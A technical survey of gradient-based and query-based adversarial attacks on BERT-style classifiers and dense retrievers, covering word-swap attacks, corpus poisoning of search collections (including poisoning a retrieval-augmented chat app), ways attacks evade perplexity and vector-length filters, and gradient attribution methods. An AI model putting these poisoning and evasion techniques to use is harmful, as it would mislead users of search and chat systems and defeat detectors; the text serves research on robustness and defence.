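An attacker can use the gradient to find real tokens that fool BERT nearly every time by taking many small steps through mixtures of token embeddings instead of one large step. The optimised loss only approximates the loss on real text, and some of the texts sampled from the final mixtures fail to fool the model even after the optimisation has succeeded.

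The fluency penalty visibly changes the text. Without the penalty, an attack on GPT-2, a left-to-right model, altered an article about Turkey's talks with the European Union so that Turkey came "a step closer to Uber". With the penalty, the attack changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union".

Converting tokens to text can also undo part of an attack. GBDA may choose two tokens that together spell "juicy", but the tokeniser may split the word differently when it processes the text again. Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens. They measured accuracy after retokenising the text, so their results include this effect.

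An attacker can sample as many altered texts as they want from the final probabilities and try them on another model without having its weights. Guo and colleagues optimised the probabilities on GPT-2 and tried the sampled texts on BERT, whose accuracy on AG News fell to 8.8% after an average of 107 attempts per text. The attacker needed to see only the label BERT chose. The attack was harder but still worked when the two models had different training sets. Probabilities optimised on a BERT trained on Yelp reduced an IMDB classifier's accuracy to 15.4%.

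GBDA can replace tokens but can't add or delete them. It also adjusts far more numbers than the result requires. For a 40-token text and BERT's vocabulary, Θ has 1.2 million entries, but Guo and colleagues report that most successful texts need only a few changed tokens.

### Reading text back through the masked-word head

In the "bark" experiment, back-projection only returned the original word. *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by converting vectors to text much later. The moved vectors first pass through several layers of BERT, which amplify the movement, and the masked-word head then predicts a token at each position. The head has learned which words fit a context, so it is more likely to return sensible text than a search for the nearest embedding.

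Their attack, T-PGD, computes gradients on the attacker's own fine-tuned BERT. It needs only the chosen labels of the victim, the classifier under attack. It masks one random word, adds a little random noise, and then repeats these steps:

1. Run the moved vectors through the first m layers and decode the result into text.
2. If the text is new and closer in meaning to the original than any earlier candidate, try it on the victim.
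3. If the victim errs, the similarity is above a threshold and the text has no antonym of an original word, stop.
4. Otherwise, move the vectors a short way along the gradient and return to step 1.

The search moves the vectors using the same formula as FreeLB. If an attempt fails, the search continues from the moved vectors rather than from the embeddings of the decoded words. Several moves that are each too short to change a word can therefore change one together.

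Decoding at an earlier layer fools the victim more often but changes the meaning more. Yuan and colleagues decoded at layer 10 for the film-review sentences of SST-2, layer 11 for MNLI and layer 7 for AG's News.

They compared T-PGD with GBDA and several attacks that need no gradient, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack. The table gives success rates against BERT.

| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI | AG's News |
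|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.4% | 72.3% | 88.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 90.4% | 87.7% | 81.3% |
| GBDA | 57.2% | 61.3% | 77.7% |
| T-PGD | 97.0% | 94.0% | 94.5% |

On the first two tasks, T-PGD's texts were also closer to the originals than the other attacks' texts. On AG's News, they were less similar to the originals than those of TextFooler or BERT-Attack, so part of T-PGD's advantage there may come from making larger changes.

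To test whether the gradient mattered, Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient-based movements with random ones of the same mean and variance. The success rate on SST-2 fell from 97.0% to 47.5%. This is clear evidence that the direction of the gradient helps, but the rest of the procedure, with its masked word, decoder and many attempts, still fools BERT almost half the time without any gradient.

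In another test, removing the part of the loss that rewards the decoder for recovering the original sentence raised the success rate against BERT to 100%. The similarity score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the text became much less fluent.

T-PGD also needs many attempts. Against XLNet, another transformer, it averaged 211 per SST-2 text, compared with 67 for BERT-Attack, and both attacks succeeded about 97% of the time. A shorter search reduced T-PGD's average to 90 attempts, but also reduced its success rate to 89.3%. However, BERT-Attack changed 23.8% of the text, compared with 14.8% for T-PGD, and had access to the victim model's confidence as well as its label.

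### Attacks that need no gradient, and A2T

Many word-swap attacks first rank words by importance, then try replacing them in that order. TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one in turn and rerunning the classifier. It chooses replacements whose word vectors are close to the original word's, and rejects altered texts that score too low on similarity to the original text. BERT-Attack gets its replacements from a masked language model, which takes the surrounding sentence into account.

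A2T ranks the words with a gradient instead. For a 40-word text, one backward pass replaces about 40 separate runs. The attack then tests the replacement words on the classifier, so it needs the gradient only to find promising positions. This is much easier than predicting which of 30,000 tokens will most disrupt the classifier's prediction.

*WADBERT* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of attack on a classifier that uses two BERT-style encoders to detect malicious web requests. A2T-MLM is a version of A2T that takes its replacements from a masked-word model, as BERT-Attack, BAE-R and CLARE do. CLARE can also insert and merge words. CSIC2010 and SR-BH2020 are collections of web requests, and the last two columns refer to CSIC2010.

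| Attack | Success, CSIC2010 | Success, SR-BH2020 | Share of text changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 15.8% | 18.6% | 7.1% | 0.92 |
| BERT-Attack | 16.6% | 26.5% | 8.3% | 0.92 |
| BAE-R | 20.7% | 22.9% | 8.3% | 0.87 |
| CLARE | 24.5% | 31.3% | 36.8% | 0.84 |
| A2T-MLM | 35.1% | 36.3% | 10.8% | 0.86 |

A2T-MLM, the only attack that uses a gradient, did best on both collections. Luo and colleagues suggest that its ranking of the words may be the reason. This is possible, but deleting a word and rerunning the classifier measures that word's effect directly, while a gradient only estimates it. Using a gradient should make the ranking faster, but it is less clear why the ranking would be better. A2T-MLM also changed more of the text than TextFooler, BERT-Attack or BAE-R, which could explain some of its lead.

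A2T-MLM needed 7 queries per request on CSIC2010, compared with 52 for TextFooler and 108 for BERT-Attack. Luo and colleagues warn against comparing these counts directly, because A2T-MLM also gets information from the gradient, which the query count leaves out.

On ordinary English, the order seems to be reversed, with TextFooler succeeding more often than A2T. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on classifiers that detect biased and hateful text. Against BERT on the hate-speech data, TextFooler and A2T averaged a 49.0% success rate. In a separate experiment on the same data, A2T alone succeeded 30.6% of the time. If A2T did about as well in both experiments, TextFooler's rate was about 67%.

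### Why these results give no ranking

The results for AG News show that a success rate means little outside its own study. Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler, BERT-Attack and GBDA against a BERT classifier for this task, as did Yuan and colleagues. The success rates in the first column follow from the accuracy that Guo and colleagues report before and after each attack. Their GBDA figure is for the attack optimised on GPT-2.

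| Attack | Guo and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 90.7% | 77.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 88.9% | 81.3% |
| TextFooler | 86.8% | 88.7% |

The order is exactly reversed. The two BERT classifiers were different, with accuracies of 95.1% and 91.2% on unaltered articles. Settings such as the similarity threshold or the number of attempts may also have differed.

A classifier's earlier training can also affect how easily it is fooled. Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on other kinds of biased text before its final task, a small set of gender-bias examples. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 76.8% to 77.8%, but the average success rate of the two attacks rose from 43.6% to 55.8%. Adding altered texts to the training data had mixed effects. After three training tasks in sequence, it had cut A2T's success rate on gender bias from 33.1% to 26.4% but raised it on hate speech from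 21.6% to 25.3%.

The constraints probably matter most. TextFooler checks whole sentences with the Universal Sentence Encoder, while A2T uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, so a similarity score of 0.9 from one may not mean the same as 0.9 from the other. GBDA has no hard limit and can accept a large change of meaning if the rest of its loss improves enough. Yuan and colleagues found that GBDA changed 45% of the text when attacking XLNet on SST-2.

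A fair test of the gradient would change only how words are chosen and keep the same victim model, candidate words, similarity check and number of attempts. Yuan and colleagues' test with random movements comes closest to this. Comparisons between complete attacks, such as A2T and TextFooler, change several of these factors at once.

### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

If a word swap changes the correct label and the classifier's prediction changes to match, the classifier is still right, but an automatic count records a successful attack. Guo and colleagues, citing a 2020 study by Morris and others, criticize word-replacement attacks for often producing text that is ungrammatical or no longer has the original meaning.

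One of Guo and colleagues' examples has this problem. The premise is that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official limits where such limits are available. The original conclusion, "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water", contradicts it. GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the classifier changed its answer from contradiction to implication. A human reader might well do the same, since the new sentence means that limits exist.

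A similarity score may not catch such a change. The two versions of the pesticide sentence share a subject and nearly all their words, and vectors that summarise whole sentences often stay close in such cases. Guo and colleagues themselves observe that inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Yuan and colleagues asked three people to label 300 SST-2 texts without knowing where each came from. Of these, 100 were original sentences, BERT-Attack generated 100, and T-PGD generated the other 100.

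| Source | Agreement with the original label | Grammar and fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 4.63 |
| BERT-Attack | 48% | 3.41 |
| T-PGD | 68% | 3.52 |

The task has only two labels, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. On average, readers could no longer tell from the BERT-Attack sentences whether the reviewer liked the film. With 100 texts from each source, these percentages could be off by about 10 points, but the gap between the original sentences and either attack is much larger.

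Multiplying each success rate by the share of altered sentences that judges still gave the original label provides a rough correction. BERT-Attack's 90% success on SST-2 becomes about 43%, and T-PGD's 97% becomes about 66%. Even these figures may be too high, because some judges will have guessed the original label correctly from a garbled sentence.

The most direct reply to the objection is to restrict the changes further. HotFlip did so at word level, and its success rate fell to 2%. It used a different network and a cruder search, so the figure doesn't transfer to BERT, but it suggests that strict rules remove a large share of the apparent successes. T-PGD instead uses a search that prefers similar text. Its texts kept the original label more often than BERT-Attack's did, so better methods can help, though about a third of the labels still changed.

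The objection is weaker for character edits. HotFlip's misspellings lowered human readers' accuracy by less than two percentage points but made the classifier mislabel nearly every text. However, the misspellings are easy to see, and a spelling checker might correct many of them before the text reaches the classifier.

Another defence is that readers don't notice the changes, but whether readers notice a change is separate from whether it preserves the meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" would sound natural and reverse the review, while "There is varying assigned value" sounds odd and has a new meaning. Guo and colleagues tested whether people notice by showing them pairs of Yelp texts, one altered and one not, and giving them 10 seconds to pick the altered one. Participants were right 76% of the time for GBDA and 78% for BAE, where guessing would give 50%. If they guessed at random whenever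 they saw nothing wrong, participants noticed the alteration in about half of the pairs.

*Evasion Attacks* (October 2026) treats the objection as settled and concludes from the earlier work that a robustness test has to consider meaning, fluency and the validity of each change as well as the number of changed labels. In some settings, validity is a stricter requirement than meaning. Luo and colleagues note that their similarity scores do not guarantee that an altered web request is still well-formed or a working attack. If it is neither, letting it through may do no harm.

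BERT is still vulnerable to word swaps. Even by the corrected figures, an attacker can fool it on roughly half or more of SST-2 sentences without changing the sentiment a reader would see in them. But a fall in accuracy from 95% to 4% overstates the number of genuine errors, and only human readers can establish by how much.

### ModernBERT

There seems to be no published gradient-based word-swap attack on a ModernBERT classifier. Recent work still targets older models. *Breaking BERT* (2025) describes a gradient attack on a BERT classifier of Twitter sentiment, and Turbal and colleagues used BERT and RoBERTa as encoders. Nothing in ModernBERT's design rules out such an attack, since the model accepts vectors as input and gradients can be computed for them. GBDA, however, would need a left-to-right language model that shares ModernBERT's vocabulary.

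The closest evidence comes from detectors of machine-written text. In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven encoders to distinguish news articles written by people from articles written by 13 language models. They set each detector's threshold so that it misclassified 1% of the human-written articles. On unaltered text, ModernBERT identified 94.3% of the machine-written articles and BERT identified 88.7%.

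They next trained ModernBERT on both altered and unaltered articles and tested it on several kinds of alteration. AUROC, in the last column, measures how well the detector separates the two groups across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Alteration | Machine-written articles caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 43.5% | 0.967 |
| Mixed character changes | 59.3% | 0.961 |
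| Synonyms | 69.6% | 0.962 |
| Mixed word changes | 53.3% | 0.940 |
| Paraphrase | 51.2% | 0.935 |
| Mixed sentence changes | 48.8% | 0.921 |

Teja and colleagues conclude that the training protects ModernBERT against surface noise but not against whole-sentence rewrites. The AUROC column supports this, but the detection rates support it less clearly because the lowest rate is for a character-level change.

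The small number of human-written articles may explain the disagreement. The collection has 1,087, and a tenth of them, about 109, went into the test set. One per cent of 109 is about one article, so the threshold depends on the one or two human-written articles that most resemble machine text. The AUROC uses all the articles and is probably more reliable here.

Teja and colleagues call their attacks white-box, but they describe no use of gradients, and typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases don't require the model's weights. An attacker who chose each change to suit this particular detector could probably cause more errors with fewer changes, so their figures don't establish a worst case.

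These results also don't show whether ModernBERT is harder to fool than BERT, because the study reports no results for BERT on altered articles or for ModernBERT without the extra training. A second detector, also built on ModernBERT, did much better, catching 82.6% of the machine-written articles after mixed sentence changes. It also receives numbers that measure how much a text differs from a cleaned-up version of itself, so the improvement comes from this information and not from the encoder.

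## Experiments and a reproduction study on search encoders

A dense retriever is a search system that uses an encoder to turn each query and each passage in a collection into a single vector. It returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds a few passages to the collection that are crafted to rank highly for many queries. This is easy if the collection draws on public sites such as Wikipedia or Reddit.

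An attacker has more freedom with a search encoder than with a classifier, because a crafted passage doesn't have to keep the meaning of an earlier text. The main objection to word-swap attacks, that they can change the meaning, therefore mostly doesn't apply. But the passage has to outscore millions of real ones, often for queries the attacker has never seen.

### How the attack builds a passage

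Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, introduced the attack in this form. Earlier attacks had mostly edited existing passages to change their rank for one query or a few. Let E_q(q) be the vector of a query q, E_p(a) the vector of a passage a, and Q a set of training queries. The attacker looks for the passage that maximises the average similarity

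(1/|Q|) Σ E_q(q)·E_p(a), summed over all q in Q

The search starts from a random 50-token passage in the collection. At each step it picks a random position, computes the gradient of the similarity with respect to the input embedding there, and uses the swap estimate to score every token in the vocabulary. It then runs the encoder on the passage with each of the 100 best-scoring tokens in that position and makes the swap that gives the highest true similarity. Over 5,000 steps, the search makes about 500,000 of these encoder runs. To build several passages, the attacker clusters similar training queries and builds one passage per cluster.

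The results are gibberish with some relevant words. A passage built for basketball questions, for example, contains "bulls" and "russell".

Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful on a test query if at least one crafted passage appeared in the top 20 results. On Natural Questions, which has 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, a single crafted passage succeeded on 84.2% of test queries against Contriever, a BERT-sized retriever. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the queries against each of the five retrievers tested.

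The passages also worked on subjects they weren't built for. Fifty passages built for Natural Questions succeeded on 94.1% of the queries in FiQA, a collection of financial questions. The attack became weaker when each passage had to begin with a conspiracy theory about chemtrails, but ten such passages still succeeded 59.6% of the time. The attack failed against BM25, an older method that matches words instead of vectors. The search produced passages such as "what" repeated 50 times, and none reached the top 20.

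### The 2025 reproduction

In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code on the same five retrievers. They kept the 50-token passages, 5,000 steps and 100 candidates, and repeated most experiments with five random seeds. They also wrote a faster version of the code.

The original program took about four hours on one graphics card to build a passage, mostly because it computed a separate similarity and gradient for every query in a batch. The faster version first averages the query vectors. This gives the same objective, because the average of several dot products with E_p(a) equals the dot product of E_p(a) with the average vector. This change and batch processing cut the time to 15 minutes. Five runs of 50 passages against one retriever take about 63 hours with the faster version. They would have taken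 1,000 hours with the original code, which is why Li and colleagues ran that experiment only once.

The table gives the success rates on Natural Questions. Each cell lists the original result, then the result from rerunning the original code, then the result from the faster version. Contriever-ms is Contriever after further training on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages. DPR-nq and DPR-mul are two versions of another retriever, the first trained on Natural Questions alone and the second on several datasets.

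| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 / 80.1 / 73.1% | 98.1 / 97.2 / 96.9% | 99.4 / 99.2 / 99.4% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 / 48.4 / 44.6% | 52.5 / 84.0 / 82.5% | 80.9 / 96.0 / 95.4% |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0% | 3.8 / 1.3 / 2.9% | 18.8 / 7.0 / 12.0% |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0% | 10.6 / 7.0 / 11.3% | 28.3 / 24.4 / 31.5% |
| ANCE | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.9% | 14.7 / 14.3 / 22.2% | 34.3 / 34.5 / 43.4% |

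The reproduction study confirmed most of the original findings, including the very large differences between retrievers. In the rerun, a single passage succeeded on 80.1% of queries against Contriever and on none against DPR-nq.

Contriever-ms is the exception. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original 0.5% and say that the original team had not answered their email. But a single typing error can't explain why the rerun also gave much higher rates with 10 and 50 passages. On MS MARCO, 50 passages succeeded 34.9% of the time in the original and 95.3% in the rerun. Zhong and colleagues also report the 80.9% twice, the second time in a test of passage length. A different copy of the model or a search that stopped early seems more likely. Li and colleagues found that extra steps help most when there is only one passage, so stopping early would have lowered the one-passage result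 most.

The result of a single run can depend heavily on chance. With one passage against Contriever, the faster version's success rate had a standard deviation of 19.9 percentage points across the five seeds, compared with 2.7 for the original code. Li and colleagues attribute this to using a single gradient instead of a sum of gradients. But for the same batch of queries, the two differ only by a constant factor and rank the candidates identically. Some other difference between the programs, such as how they draw their batches, is a more likely cause. With ten passages, the standard deviation was only 0.4 points, so a single run is much more reliable in that setting.

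The MS MARCO results deserve less weight. Li and colleagues list 6,980 test queries, but the rates from their five single runs (97.7%, 95.3%, 4.7%, 25.6% and 11.6%) match 42, 41, 2, 11 and 5 successes out of 43. The program probably used TREC DL 19, a well-known set of 43 test queries for the same passages. If so, each query is worth 2.3 percentage points, and small differences between retrievers mean little.

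### Why Contriever is so easy to fool

All five retrievers score a passage by a dot product, which depends on the passage vector's length as well as its direction:

E_q(q)·E_p(a) = |E_q(q)| |E_p(a)| cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. No single passage vector can point towards every query vector, but a very long one scores highly with any query vector that points even slightly the same way.

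Li and colleagues measured these lengths in a second experiment, in which the attacker knew no queries and the search targeted the average vector of a cluster of passages. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, the vectors of the crafted passages for Contriever had an average length of 8.51, versus 1.69 for normal passages. A crafted passage could therefore match a normal passage's score with a cosine a fifth as large. For Dragon+, a more recent retriever, the lengths were 70.87 and 65.65, which gives the attacker little advantage.

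The success rates fit this explanation. On both ArguAna and FiQA, passages crafted without any queries succeeded on more than 80% of test queries against Contriever and Contriever-ms. These passages amounted to 0.01% of the collection, or about one passage for ArguAna and six for FiQA. The same attack had little effect on Dragon+ or either version of DPR. Contriever did just as badly on FiQA as on ArguAna, even though ArguAna is easier to attack. ArguAna's queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words, so they resemble the passages, while FiQA's queries average only 11 words.

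As a simple defence, Zhong and colleagues shortened every passage vector longer than 1.75 to that length. The formula they print has its fraction upside down and would lengthen the vectors. On Natural Questions with 50 crafted passages, the defence cut the attack's success rate against Contriever from 99.4% to 0.6%. The share of queries for which the retriever found a correct passage in its top 20 fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. They also found that GPT-2 could separate crafted passages from real ones almost perfectly by how unlikely their wording was. Neither test involved an attacker who knew about the defence.

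### Transfer between retrievers

The attack needs white-box access. An attacker who lacks a retriever's weights could build passages on a public retriever instead, but these rarely work on the target. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% between similar models, such as Contriever and Contriever-ms, and no transfer between different families. Li and colleagues tried every pairing of seven retrievers on Natural Questions, and most of the success rates were 0.0%.

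They suggest that the search relies too heavily on one model's gradients and that token embeddings differ between models. Some word-swap attacks did transfer between classifiers, as GBDA's did from GPT-2 to BERT. The difference may be that those texts stayed close to real ones and only had to change one label, whereas a poisoned passage has to score higher than nearly every real passage in the collection, which probably requires exploiting quirks of one encoder.

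### Changing the encoder's output vectors

The same group then tried to avoid searching through tokens. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) start from a real document and change the vector the encoder outputs for each token. A second network, which they train in advance, turns the changed vectors back into text. On unaltered documents from Natural Questions, it recovers about 99% of the tokens.

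For each document, a small third network learns how to move the vectors by minimising

loss = distance from the original vectors − min(token difference, 5)

The first term is the mean squared distance. The second is the cross-entropy between the original tokens and the decoded ones, which rises as the text becomes less like the original. Without the cap of 5, the program could keep lowering the loss by making the text more different, even if the vectors moved far apart. The attacker needs no queries, because a nonsensical document with nearly the same vector as a popular one should appear in the same search results.

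The loss is computed on the moved vectors, but the retriever encodes only the decoded text, and nothing in the loss guarantees that the new vector will be close to the moved one. This may explain why the attack reaches the very top of the rankings less often than HotFlip. Against SimLM, another BERT-style retriever, the attack's documents reached the top ten for 49.0% of the sampled queries on Natural Questions, compared with 77.3% for HotFlip. HotFlip was also ahead on the other five datasets.

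The new attack took 128 seconds per document on Natural Questions, compared with 588 for the fast version of HotFlip. Its text was also more natural as measured by perplexity (how badly a language model predicts a text), which averaged 231, compared with 8,022 for HotFlip. On a collection of questions from Quora, a perplexity filter could easily pick out HotFlip's documents but was much less able to separate the new attack's documents from real ones.

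Li and colleagues also report better transfer to other models, but their measure of success is lenient. It counts an attack on a query as successful if the crafted document ranks above the lowest-ranked relevant document. This is easy on TREC DL 19, which has about 95 relevant documents per query. Against SimLM, documents made by adding random noise to the vectors succeeded on 73.5% of TREC DL 19 queries but reached the top 50 for only 4.6%.

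In a preliminary test of a defence, training SimLM on 7,000 of the crafted documents as examples of wrong answers reduced the attack's success rate by an average of 7.9% of its previous value and left search quality practically unchanged. This is a small improvement, given that the retriever was trained against the same attack.

### GASLITE

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, improved the token search with an attack called GASLITE, which changes up to 20 tokens in each round. Before choosing candidates, GASLITE averages the gradient over 50 copies of the text, each with one random token replaced, so the estimate depends less on the slope at a single point. It also discards any candidate whose text the retriever would split into different tokens. Removing any of these features lowered the success rate by 5% to 16%.

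With its standard settings, GASLITE runs 100 rounds and tests 128 candidates at each of 20 positions per round, about 256,000 exact checks in total. That is roughly half as many as the original attack makes, though GASLITE's passages are longer. Each begins with the attacker's message, followed by 100 optimised tokens.

Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked nine retrievers on MS MARCO. For each retriever, they built one passage for each of 50 known queries, and every passage ranked first for its query. Against E5, a retriever that uses cosine similarity, Zhong and colleagues' method reached the top ten only 35% of the time, while copying the query into the passage reached it 59% of the time.

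They trace much of the older method's weakness to retokenisation, which also undid a few of GBDA's changes. The older method assumes that its text will split back into the tokens it chose. The 2025 reproduction ran the same code, so it probably made the same assumption. Rerunning an experiment can reveal unstable or misreported numbers, as it did for Contriever-ms, but exposing an assumption built into the code usually takes an independent attack.

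A more realistic attacker knows the subject of the queries but not their wording. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight subjects, including Harry Potter, and built passages from half of the queries on each. Against six of the nine retrievers, ten such passages among 8.8 million reached the top ten results for more than half of the remaining queries, on average. Attacking queries on every subject at once was much harder. Even with 100 passages, the success rate was between 5% and 20% for most retrievers.

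They also inserted the average query vector directly into the collection, without any text, to measure how much the attacker loses by having to use real tokens. GASLITE achieved most of this hypothetical attack's success against every retriever. A gradient-guided search with enough exact checks can therefore come close to the success of a freely chosen vector. Fort found a far larger gap for decoders, but his attacker was trying to control long outputs with very few tokens. A retrieval attacker has 100 tokens and needs to match only one vector.

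GASLITE also works against GTE-ModernBERT, a ModernBERT encoder. It reached the top ten for every known query, and its success on unseen queries about a subject was similar to the average for the nine older retrievers. ModernBERT's newer design therefore seems to give search systems no special protection.

In a test on a complete system, Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a chat application that retrieves passages for a language model. They added ten passages built earlier from MS MARCO queries, each carrying a negative description of Harry. The application retrieved at least one of them for 13 of 20 new questions, and the language model answered seven negatively towards Harry.

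Dot-product retrievers were generally easier to attack than those that use cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Among the cosine models, those that give unrelated texts similar vectors tended to be the most vulnerable. In such models, one passage can be close to many queries at once. These correlations come from a small number of models that also differ in other ways, so they don't establish the cause.

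Filters for unlikely text and for long vectors both worked against the basic version of GASLITE. The attackers then added each filter's measure to the attack's objective. A version that also minimised GPT-2's perplexity kept most of its success against E5, as did one that used only 10 optimised tokens. The length filter was harder to evade. Against Contriever-ms, a version that penalised long vectors reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries, possibly because long vectors are what make Contriever easy to fool.

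Other defences face the same difficulty. *ProGRank* (2026), which proposes a reranking method for search results, cites benchmarks in which many defences became weaker against attacks adapted to them. Because a filter may look for crafted tokens in one part of a document, *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) includes a version of HotFlip that scatters them throughout the text.

### Recent embedding models

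Many newer retrievers use decoders instead of BERT-style encoders. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, attacked eight models with the faster version of HotFlip. The table gives top-20 success rates for five of them. Contriever and BGE-M3 are encoders, and the rest are built on decoders.

| Retriever | Natural Questions, 10 passages | Natural Questions, 50 passages | MS MARCO, 50 passages |
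|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78.8% | 94.8% | 89.3% |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3% | 21.2% | 6.1% |
| DIVER | 10.6% | 20.7% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3 | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever's rates are lower than in the 2025 reproduction and close to those of Contriever-ms, so the model tested may be the fine-tuned version. Passages built for one model again had almost no effect on another.

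Li and colleagues conclude that the decoder-based models resist poisoning better than the encoders. The difference from Contriever is very large, but Contriever is unusually weak, and BGE-M3, an encoder, did about as well as the decoder-based DIVER. A low attack success rate may also mean that the attack's search works badly on a model, especially if the rate is exactly zero. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a small Qwen3 retriever was about as vulnerable to GASLITE as the older encoders were. Their attacker targeted one subject at a time, which is easier, but also used a stronger search. The 2026 results therefore show that HotFlip fails against these models when the queries cover many subjects, but a better attack might still succeed.

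### Attacks that use only scores

An attacker may not need gradients. *TROPT* (2026) reports an attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose weights are private. The attacker tries random changes to ten passages and keeps those that raise the similarity to the average Harry Potter query. This attack and the gradient-based GASLITE, which the same study ran on E5, had success rates between 72% and 76% on 62 unseen queries, with a collection of about eight million passages. The results show that hiding the weights isn't enough protection, though they don't show that random search works as well as using gradients, because the models differ.

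*NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) uses an even simpler search. It starts with a string of 256 colons and spaces, tries one random character change at a time, and keeps the change if it makes the string more similar to the query. It rejects any string that contains a word from the query. After 50,000 attempted changes, the strings are still gibberish, but with E5 they scored higher than the best relevant passage for 92% to 99% of queries on seven datasets. In a control test on one of the datasets, random strings did so for 0.4% of queries.

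Each of these strings targets one known query in a collection of at most 57,600 passages, so the task is much easier than Zhong and colleagues'. Gupta also found limited transfer between models, which suggests the poor transfer of HotFlip's passages isn't due to gradients alone. Any search that optimises against one encoder may exploit that encoder's peculiarities.

Models that compare the query and passage in more detail were harder to fool. ColBERTv2, which keeps a separate vector for each token, gave the relevant passages the higher average score on five of the seven datasets. A small model that reads the query and passage together scored the relevant passage higher in 94.4% of pairs. BM25 ranked only 1.9% of the strings first. A search system could use the small model or BM25 as a second check on its top results, but Gupta optimised the strings against the dense retriever alone, and an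 attacker could optimise them against the second check too.

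## Tests of gradients as a measure of which words matter

Attackers can run the model to check predictions made from the gradient, but analysts often treat the gradient as a measure of how much the model depends on each word. Programs display the scores as coloured highlights over the text, and different formulas can highlight very different words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) scored one film review with several methods on the same BERT classifier. The token "eastwood" ranked first by one gradient score, last by another and somewhere in the middle by a third.

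Such disagreement is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the words in the same order.

### Three scores from the same gradient

Let F be the output under study, such as the raw score of one label, and let gᵢ be its gradient with respect to the input embedding eᵢ at position i. The simplest attribution score is the gradient norm, the length of gᵢ:

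|gᵢ| = √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + …)

A large gradient norm means that a small movement of the word's input embedding can change the output quickly. The norm is never negative, so it can't show whether the word counts for or against a label.

Gradient times input is the dot product gᵢ·eᵢ, which can have either sign. It is a first-order estimate of how much F would fall if eᵢ shrank to zero. If gᵢ = (0.3, −0.4), its norm is 0.5 whatever the token, but gradient times input is +0.2 for a token with the vector (2, 1) and −0.5 for one with the vector (1, 2).

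Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which compares the text with a baseline. The baseline b is an input that stands for missing information, such as a zero vector or the mask token at every position. The method moves all the vectors together in a straight line from the baseline to the text and averages the gradients along the way:

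IGᵢ = (eᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(b + α(e − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points. The scores have a useful sum property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(e) − F(b)

If the label's raw score is 4 for the text and 1 for the baseline, the token scores should add up to 3. If their total is far from 3, the program used too few points.

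Almost no point on the path corresponds to text. At α = 0.5, for example, every position holds a vector halfway between a word's embedding and the baseline. The gradients at these points still count as much towards the score as the gradient at the real text.

### How saturation hides an important word

Integrated gradients is meant to solve the problem of saturation, in which the output has stopped responding to a word that determined it. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function

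f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients averages a slope of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, which gives 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1.

A confident classifier's probabilities flatten out in the same way. Differentiating the margin avoids this, as it does for the loss, but doesn't help if the saturation happens inside the network. Suppose a film review says "An awful, dreadful film." and the margin depends on min(a + b, 1), where a and b are 1 if "awful" and "dreadful" are present. This quantity is 1 with either word or both, and 0 with neither. When both words are present, its gradient with respect to each of a and b is zero. Integrated gradients, starting from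 a = b = 0, gives each word 0.5.

### Three different claims about a word

When people say a word "matters", they may mean that the output is sensitive to small changes in its vector, that the prediction would change without it, or that the model used it as a person would.

In the example with two insults, the output isn't sensitive to small movements of either vector, and deleting either word alone changes nothing, but the two words together determine the prediction. The gradient correctly measures local sensitivity, and a one-word deletion test correctly measures the effect of removing that word, but neither shows that the classifier relies on the pair. Integrated gradients does show this here, although the 0.5 it assigns to each word predicts neither the effect of a small movement nor the effect of a single deletion.

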